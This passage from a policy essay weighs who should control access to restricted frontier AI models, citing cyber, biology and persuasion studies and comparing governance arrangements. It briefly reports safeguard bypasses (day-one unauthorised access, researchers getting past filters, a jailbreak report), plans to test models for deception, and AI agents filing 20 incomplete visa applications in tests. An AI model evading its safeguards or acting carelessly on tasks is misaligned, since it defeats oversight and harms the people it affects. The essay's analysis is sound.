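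How long a head start defenders need depends on how many flaws they have to fix. By convention, security researchers wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the flaw, so that users have time to install it. If writing the patch takes 14 days and installing it takes 45, defenders need 59 days, so a six-month restriction is ample for one flaw. But if a volunteer has to fix ten serious flaws one at a time, the last patch is ready after 140 days and installed after 185, when the six months are over.

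Each better model may also add to the queue of flaws to fix by finding some that the previous one missed, so defenders may need another head start each time. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

This evidence supports temporarily restricting access to the model, giving it first to people who can repair widely used software, and funding their repairs. Releasing the model to everyone before those repairs are ready would risk the mutual domination that Schmidt describes.

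### Biology

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a beginner may not be able to turn good written answers into successful laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five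 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The people with AI did make somewhat more progress along the way. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

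So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected much higher success rates, of 27% with AI and 12% without.

AI helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people, some of whom had up to 13 hours to solve them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did even better.

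One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work takes practical skill that people cannot get from text. Participants in Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, whether or not they had AI. Another explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

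The difference matters because better models could correct bad advice but might do little for poor manual skills. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November, reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The analysis found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, warns against relying on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology.

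More accurate advice might not lead to more success in the laboratory, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues also tested only novices. Trained biologists have more skill and can recognise a wrong answer, so they might gain more from the same model. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such evaluations fall short of estimating real-world risk.

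The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about what such a result would mean, and nobody can yet check it against outcomes.

None of these studies measured what wider access would do for defence. AI may help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spreads. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access with screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The same article reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public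 money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse.

The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let beginners make a virus, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. There is a reasonable case for restricting the most dangerous biological help before anyone has proved that it works, because the worst outcome could be enormous and defences are slow. That case doesn't extend to everything a biologist might ask, and most of the people a broad filter blocks are doing harmless research.

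### Persuasion

Attack and defence are harder to separate in persuasion, because the same skill can spread a false rumour or correct one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how many more points the human persuaders moved people than a non-political chat did, and how much further AI moved them than the humans did.

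| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

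AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which persuaders had given them false information.

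The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A short-lived effect could still matter in the last week of an election campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

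These results give rival campaigns a reason to want equal access, since a campaign without AI probably can't catch up by training its staff. Cheap access could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. But if two campaigns both use AI, their effects may partly cancel out while voters hear twice as many claims they cannot check. The company supplying the AI could still favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

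Wider access might protect voters by giving them their own AI systems to check what they hear, but the experiments did not test this. Labelling messages as AI-generated seems unlikely to be enough, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that it made the messages less persuasive.

Restricting the strongest new models would do little about this, because the models in these experiments were already publicly available. Limiting how much an automated account can send in each message, and how quickly, might work better. That could bring AI down to the level of a skilled human in each conversation, but one system could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

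### How well has restriction held?

Restricting a model protects people only if it keeps the capability from those who would misuse it. Restrictions can fail quickly, as they did when unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* reports that Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, about a week earlier. As reported, neither incident involved the theft of a model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off intruders.

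Leaks of access are much more common than the catastrophes in the earlier misuse calculation, and most probably lead to nothing so serious. The public record may be incomplete, because a company has little reason to announce a leak that nobody else has noticed.

Safeguards on public models can fail too. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based biology study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. That figure is self-reported and based on models from 2025, and it does not show that anyone obtained enough information to cause harm. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 were much stricter, but Amazon's researchers got past some of them within days.

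A restriction by one company also does not stop its competitors from developing similar capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result Mythos Preview achieved in April. Restriction has so far delayed and reduced access to dangerous capabilities, which is useful if defenders need two months to prepare but much less useful if they need ten years.

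### Why one rule does not fit every capability

A software company can send a repair to all its customers in a day, at almost no cost per copy. There is no equally fast and cheap way to make people immune to a new virus or to make voters better at recognising false claims. A single rule for all three capabilities is therefore hard to defend.

A company that keeps its weights private can set a different rule for each capability, as Anthropic does when it filters biology and cybersecurity requests separately. Publishing the weights releases every capability at once. Unless a developer can reliably remove the dangerous ones first, it has to base the decision to publish on the worst thing the model can do, even if nearly everyone would use the model for something else.

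### What would settle the question

| Field | What to measure | Result that would favour restriction | Result that would favour wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Time until users install a repair, and time until attackers exploit the flaw | Attackers usually get there first | Repairs usually get there first |
| Biology | Laboratory success with and without current models | AI makes success several times as likely | A large trial finds little or no benefit |
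| Persuasion | How often false claims persuade people who have their own AI assistant | The assistants make no difference | People reject many more false claims |

For computer security, researchers would need to record these times separately for large companies, volunteer projects and hospitals, since an average could hide the organisations that fall furthest behind. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks, which would show whether the strongest models threaten only weakly protected systems.

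A new biology trial would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could use fewer people if they chose easier tasks, but they would learn less about the hardest steps. They should also include trained biologists, who may become dangerous with AI's help sooner than beginners.

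## Who may decide, and under what checks

Suppose the larger biology trial showed that current models make novices several times as likely to produce a virus. Almost everyone would agree to keep that help from strangers, but they would still disagree about who should decide who gets it. In 2026, executives and officials made these decisions. Others have proposed giving all or part of the job to an industry-funded standards body, auditors backed by law, a federation of public libraries, or an international organisation.

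Five questions help to compare these arrangements:

- Are the criteria public?
- Can people appeal a refusal to someone other than the decider?
- Can the people affected remove the decider?
- Can users leave for a comparable provider?
- Could one actor capture the arrangement, meaning bend it to its own purposes?

The questions about appeal, removal and leaving come from Pettit's theory, and the question about capture comes from the fear of AI-enabled coups. Public criteria matter to both, because nobody can contest or expose a decision without knowing what it should have been based on.

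### Company discretion

A company knows its own model better than anyone else and can act fastest. If Anthropic sees a customer attacking a power grid, it can close the account within minutes. Several companies also make these decisions separately, so a firm that one executive dislikes may find another supplier.

But the company is the judge in its own case. Anthropic published requirements for its cyber tiers in October, yet an applicant it rejects can only reapply to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot remove its executives. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, grants that limiting Mythos Preview to about 50 partners may have been responsible, but objects that a private firm made such a consequential decision alone, without public deliberation.

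In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine the models that a company keeps for itself. They would be much less useful to a hospital that Anthropic had turned away, because an evaluator who thought the decision was wrong would have no power to give the hospital access.

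A company that invites evaluators in may also be able to dismiss them. Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a warning. The company set up the board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for decisions about content, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. Evaluators would be harder to ignore if they could publish their findings without the company's consent and the company could not end their contract early.

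### The order of 2 June

Some of the loudest calls for government approval came from Trump's supporters. In May more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Most people in the White House preferred light regulation, and even a voluntary scheme nearly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the signing of a draft order about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already on their way. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would become a licensing regime.

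Trump signed a version on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following:

- a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models";
- a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
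- a way for developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access.

The same section rules out any mandatory licence or permit. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. That clause is standard in such orders and doesn't affect people's existing rights under the Constitution and other laws.

A less noticed part of the order provides the best argument for government approval. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company has no duty to care about a hospital that can barely pay, but an official answers to voters who may need that hospital. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also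 says that the administration is not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

Frazier and Rozenshtein fear that it could be. They think a classified benchmark combined with a say over trusted partners gives officials a means of doing that, and that firms without early access may be less prepared for new attacks. They still favour a settled process, because without one the government gets access through back channels on terms that change from case to case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who described that alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless".

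Review also takes staff. The draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss had a 90-day window, and they cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that pace, reviewers would have six models to review at once if they kept each for 90 days, and about two if they kept each for 30.

### Who approves the partner lists?

The government's role soon grew. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reprints the story.

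Accounts differ on what this meant for Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026) states in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both partner lists now require government approval. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a fuller Greek summary of CNBC's report, says that the two programmes might need such approval if the government put the new mechanism into practice. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, as Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* also reports.

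The claim of a formal veto therefore rests on anonymous sources. The claim of strong influence can be supported without them, because Anthropic itself has described the government's part in expanding Glasswing, restoring Mythos 5 and vetting applicants for the highest cyber tier.

This influence leaves companies free only if it is an offer they can refuse rather than a threat. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the Commerce Department imposed the June shutdown through a private letter, apparently after a jailbreak report and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The shutdown relied on export-control powers, which the order on voluntary review does not change. A developer considering declining the voluntary review knows that officials also have those powers.

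The two phone calls are also relevant to capture. If the accounts are right, one call stopped an order that several agencies had prepared, and the other helped take two models away from every customer. Neither caller had to convince a court or a legislature, or give reasons in public.

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The article also reports industry fears that firms will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

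The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays what three sources told Axios: the framework covers only closed models, and it limits how a company's own employees can use a new model during the 30-day review. If this is accurate, the limit on employees would restrain insiders, as Forethought recommends. But the exemption for open models would let a developer avoid review by publishing its model's weights, a release that nobody can reverse.

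Several people and groups objected to the secrecy. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who thinks the First Amendment protects people who build and use AI, asked "What factors are they using?" in The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its "opaque" standards, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In September, more than 25 groups from left and right asked for the White House AI framework to be made public in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, companies competed for trusted-partner status, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests may be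 among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the agencies published the cyber benchmark, a developer could tune a model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign government could learn what worries the National Security Agency. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, such as a hospital or a bank, would reveal nothing of that kind. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not for secret partner criteria, so officials could publish those criteria without amending the order.

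### From private to public domination

Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's discretion has a reason to want the state to control it, but a republican also has to ask who controls the state. Pettit wants to deny the state the power to single people out, and an official who can strike one bank off a partner list has that power. Admitting every bank with a good security record under a published law gives no one that power.

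Moving the decision to the state can leave people worse off. As long as companies decide separately, a researcher whom Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI. If one government office approves every company's list, a researcher it refuses has no other American supplier to try. Even if the office approves her, she still needs the company to agree.

Voluntary cooperation makes it harder to find out who is responsible. When a hospital asks why it is missing from the list, the company can say that the government objected, and the government can say that the company decided. The hospital will struggle to challenge the refusal because neither accepts responsibility for it.

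The state has advantages that no company can match. Americans can vote a president out, legislators can demand documents, and courts can strike down an unlawful order. Stanger compares the June framework to China's system, in which a government agency reviews models before release and settles the real terms privately with a few national champions. She sees "no exit, no franchise, no appeal" in such centralisation. That overstates the likeness, since Americans have a vote that matters. But a presidential election every four years is slow protection against a refusal that does its damage in six months, and foreign users, such as a hospital in Toronto, have no say in that election.

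Pettit's own remedies suggest a system in which Congress sets the criteria in public, officials or companies apply them, and a court or tribunal hears appeals, examining secret evidence in private where necessary. A refusal under such a system would come closer to passing Pettit's tough-luck test. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators already follow this pattern by asking for an unclassified account of the process and standards, with a classified annex if necessary. Frazier and Rozenshtein likewise conclude that stability will have to come from Congress as long as a call can change the president's policy.

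A drawback of this remedy is that legislation is slow, and criteria that Congress wrote for Mythos Preview might not suit the next model. Lawmakers could let an agency update the details, provided the agency published each change and someone could challenge it.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body that stands between the companies and the state. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that polices Wall Street with the industry's money and under the supervision of a federal agency. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

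1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. Developers at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for cyber, biological and other dangers, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
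4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The plan's main attraction is competence. Industry money could pay for talented staff and enough computing power to run large tests, which a government agency might not afford. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The same rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, while startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. A developer could then expect the same treatment as its competitors, regardless of which of them had recently lobbied the White House.

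Industry funding is also the plan's weakness. The companies that pay for the body would know more about its subject than anyone else, and they would gain from tests that they can pass easily and newcomers can't afford. Hassabis, whose own company's models would be among those tested, wants independent experts and open-source representatives on the board but doesn't say who would appoint them or how anyone could appeal.

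Stanger thinks the proposal is much better than the improvised interventions of 2026, but expects it to fail as Facebook's Oversight Board did, because the industry would pay for its own overseer. The comparison fits only in part, since Facebook created its board alone and kept the power to change the rules around it. Hassabis's body would have federal supervision and could eventually keep a model off the American market, and the Oversight Board had no comparable power over Facebook. Whether the federal supervision is real would depend on who appoints the new body's board and whether the government can overrule it.

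Her other objection is harder to answer. A model could pass every test while its users still could not switch to another provider or check what the company was running. The body would decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but not which hospitals get the version without safeguards. A hospital that Anthropic had turned away would therefore gain nothing from the body unless it also had authority over the criteria for restricted access.

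Amodei would go further, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). He wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees air safety, with the power to block a release from the first day. Such an agency could stop a dangerous model sooner than a voluntary body could. It would also give officials more power over each developer, which makes public criteria and a right of appeal more urgent.

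In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the watchdog he proposed would be operating before the end of the year. In September the White House and the companies agreed to a looser arrangement.

### Audits by promise and by law

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. It commits each company to controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team and an outside auditor that each check those controls, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems are fixed.

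As Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, outside audit rests on the principle, familiar from banking and manufacturing, that managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. Outside audit also suits a technology that changes quickly, because an auditor can test whatever safeguards a company uses at the time, while a law that prescribed every safeguard might be out of date within a year.

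But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". It imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not define what the auditors must test. A company that received a bad report could ignore it, though its reputation might suffer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that the June order had set up.

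The alternative is to require audits by statute, as Illinois does with its bill SB 315. A legal duty still applies if a new chief executive loses interest, and a statute can impose fines for failures and require companies to publish the results. It can also define who is independent enough to act as auditor. Without that definition, a company may replace an auditor who finds too much with one who finds less, whether the audit is voluntary or required.

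However, a single state is a weak base for such a law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly regime of state laws, and the heads of the leading AI companies also want national rules. If all fifty states required different audits, small developers would find it hardest to comply.

An audit is also limited in scope, because an auditor can confirm that Anthropic followed its own rules in refusing a hospital and never consider whether those rules were fair. Lawmakers could widen the audit by requiring auditors to examine a sample of refusals and report how often the company departed from its published criteria. Applicants would then at least know whether the company follows them reliably, though only an appeal could change the decision in an individual case.

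### The accord since October

The administration has since tried to turn the accord into something outsiders can check. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

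Clayton has said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting, and that Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Reporting would be the first part of the scheme that companies could not decline. The government would learn about harm that AI systems have done, but the reports wouldn't help an applicant whom a company had refused.

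On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The auditors will start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Unlike the September text, the dates give outsiders something definite to check, though companies face no penalty for missing them.

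Clayton's group has said little in public about who should get restricted models. Its work has focused on whether the companies control their systems, but a company with perfect control of its system can still choose its users badly.

### A federation of libraries

Stanger would spread the decision across many local institutions. She argues that a few firms are writing a kind of constitution for public life, and that its structure will outlast the good intentions of the people now in charge. Her alternative makes four promises:

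- **Tiering.** Users of the most dangerous capabilities would have to prove who and where they are, as a driver's licence does, while everything less dangerous stays open.
- **Privacy.** Operators could prove what software their machines are running without being able to read what users do on them. Apple already offers something similar to its customers.
- **Federation.** Local organisations that answer to their communities would run the system's parts and connect them through open standards.
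- **Portability.** Users could take the history and corrections they have built up to another provider, as they take a phone number to another carrier.

Portability matters most to her because she thinks being able to leave makes a person "a citizen" rather than "a subject". Her argument is close to the republican case for exit. Portability would help a hospital that has spent a year adapting a model to its work.

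The local unit would be a small AI system with a fixed purpose, which Stanger calls Kami, from the Japanese word for a spirit of a particular place. A county historical society might keep one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and shows the box and folder each answer came from. If a resident notices a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The system has limited computing power and shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew it.

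Public libraries would host many of these systems. The United States has about 9,000, which already share catalogues and lend to one another without any company in control. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. She estimates that the full federation would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, or $10 billion to $15 billion a year, compared with the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies expect to spend on infrastructure this year. No system on this scale exists to test her estimates against.

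Her best evidence on how ordinary people might write the rules comes from Taiwan. When deepfake investment scams spread there in 2024, the government recruited 447 citizens through randomly sent text messages and had them deliberate online. Many at first favoured legally requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had written their concerns into an anti-fraud law. A similar panel, whose members would have no product to sell, could help draft the criteria for access to restricted models.

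The Taiwanese case does not show that a library can run a powerful AI system, and the federation's main failure is that it leaves the most capable models with the companies that already build them. A county library with limited computing won't train a rival to Mythos 5. It could rent a model from Anthropic, which could then cut it off, or run an open model that is some months behind the best ones. Tiering also needs somebody to decide which capabilities are dangerous and whose credentials are good enough. Proof of identity makes an attacker easier to find afterwards, but it is little help in judging what a user intends. For the capabilities that companies restricted in 2026, Stanger's plan would still need the kind of decider it is meant to avoid.

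For everyday uses, control by local library boards protects against capture better than any other arrangement. Someone who took over one board would control only that library's system, and residents could use the library in the next town. That protection weakens if every library depends on the same model, because whoever controls the model can then influence all of them.

### An international body

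Every arrangement so far, apart from company discretion, gives the decision to institutions in one country. Foreign users, whom the June directive cut off, have the clearest complaint. An international body with representatives from their countries could at least require notice and reasons before a government withdrew a model that foreign hospitals relied on. It could also test models once for everybody, instead of leaving each government to negotiate its own access.

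Hassabis hopes that the American body he proposes would lead to shared international standards and access for everyone. According to Axios, the company leaders who called for regulation in July agree that the United States should set the terms for a body with international reach. Foreigners would then be subject to the rules without having much say in who writes them, so for a republican the arrangement would do little to solve the problem of domination.

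If a body gave its member states an equal say, the United States could still ignore a ruling it disliked, because it has most of the chips and the strongest models. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons in much the same way. If every large state had a veto, any one of them could block access for everyone else. People can also rarely remove such a body's officials except by pressing their own governments to do it.

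Stanger draws a more hopeful lesson from the ban on chemical weapons, which she says held because armies had come to accept it. She says declarations change behaviour only slightly. An agreement about access might work in the same way if companies and ministries got used to giving notice and reasons at home before anyone asked them to do so abroad. But these habits would take years to form, and the models change every few months.

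### The arrangements compared

The answers for government approval describe how officials have applied the June order, while those for the standards body, the federation and the international body describe proposals. Under audits, the company still chooses the users, so several of the answers for audits depend on what the company does.

| Arrangement | Are the criteria public? | Can people appeal a refusal? | Can those affected remove the decider? | Can users leave? | Could one actor capture it? |
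|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | In part | Only to the same company | No | Yes for ordinary work, rarely for restricted tools | Yes, the company's executives |
| Company discretion with embedded evaluators | In part | Only to the same company | No | As above | Yes, but evaluators might notice |
| Government approval under the June order | No | The order provides no procedure | American voters can, foreigners cannot | Not if one office approves every company's list | Yes, a president or someone who has his ear |
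| Standards body on the FINRA model | Thresholds perhaps, test questions no | Hassabis does not say | Depends on who appoints the board | Only to models below the threshold or outside the US market | The companies that pay for it might |
| Audit by statute | If the law requires it | Only if the law adds an appeal | Voters can replace the lawmakers, not the executives | As under company discretion | Harder if the company cannot choose a lenient auditor |
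| White House accord | It sets none for access | No | No | As under company discretion | Yes, each company runs its own controls |
| Stanger's federation | Yes, in each local charter | To a local board | Yes, locally, and each system expires unless renewed | Yes, with their data | Hard locally, easier for whoever supplies the model |
| International body | Yes, if the treaty is public | If the treaty provides for it | Only through member governments | Hardly, if its rules apply everywhere | The strongest states might |
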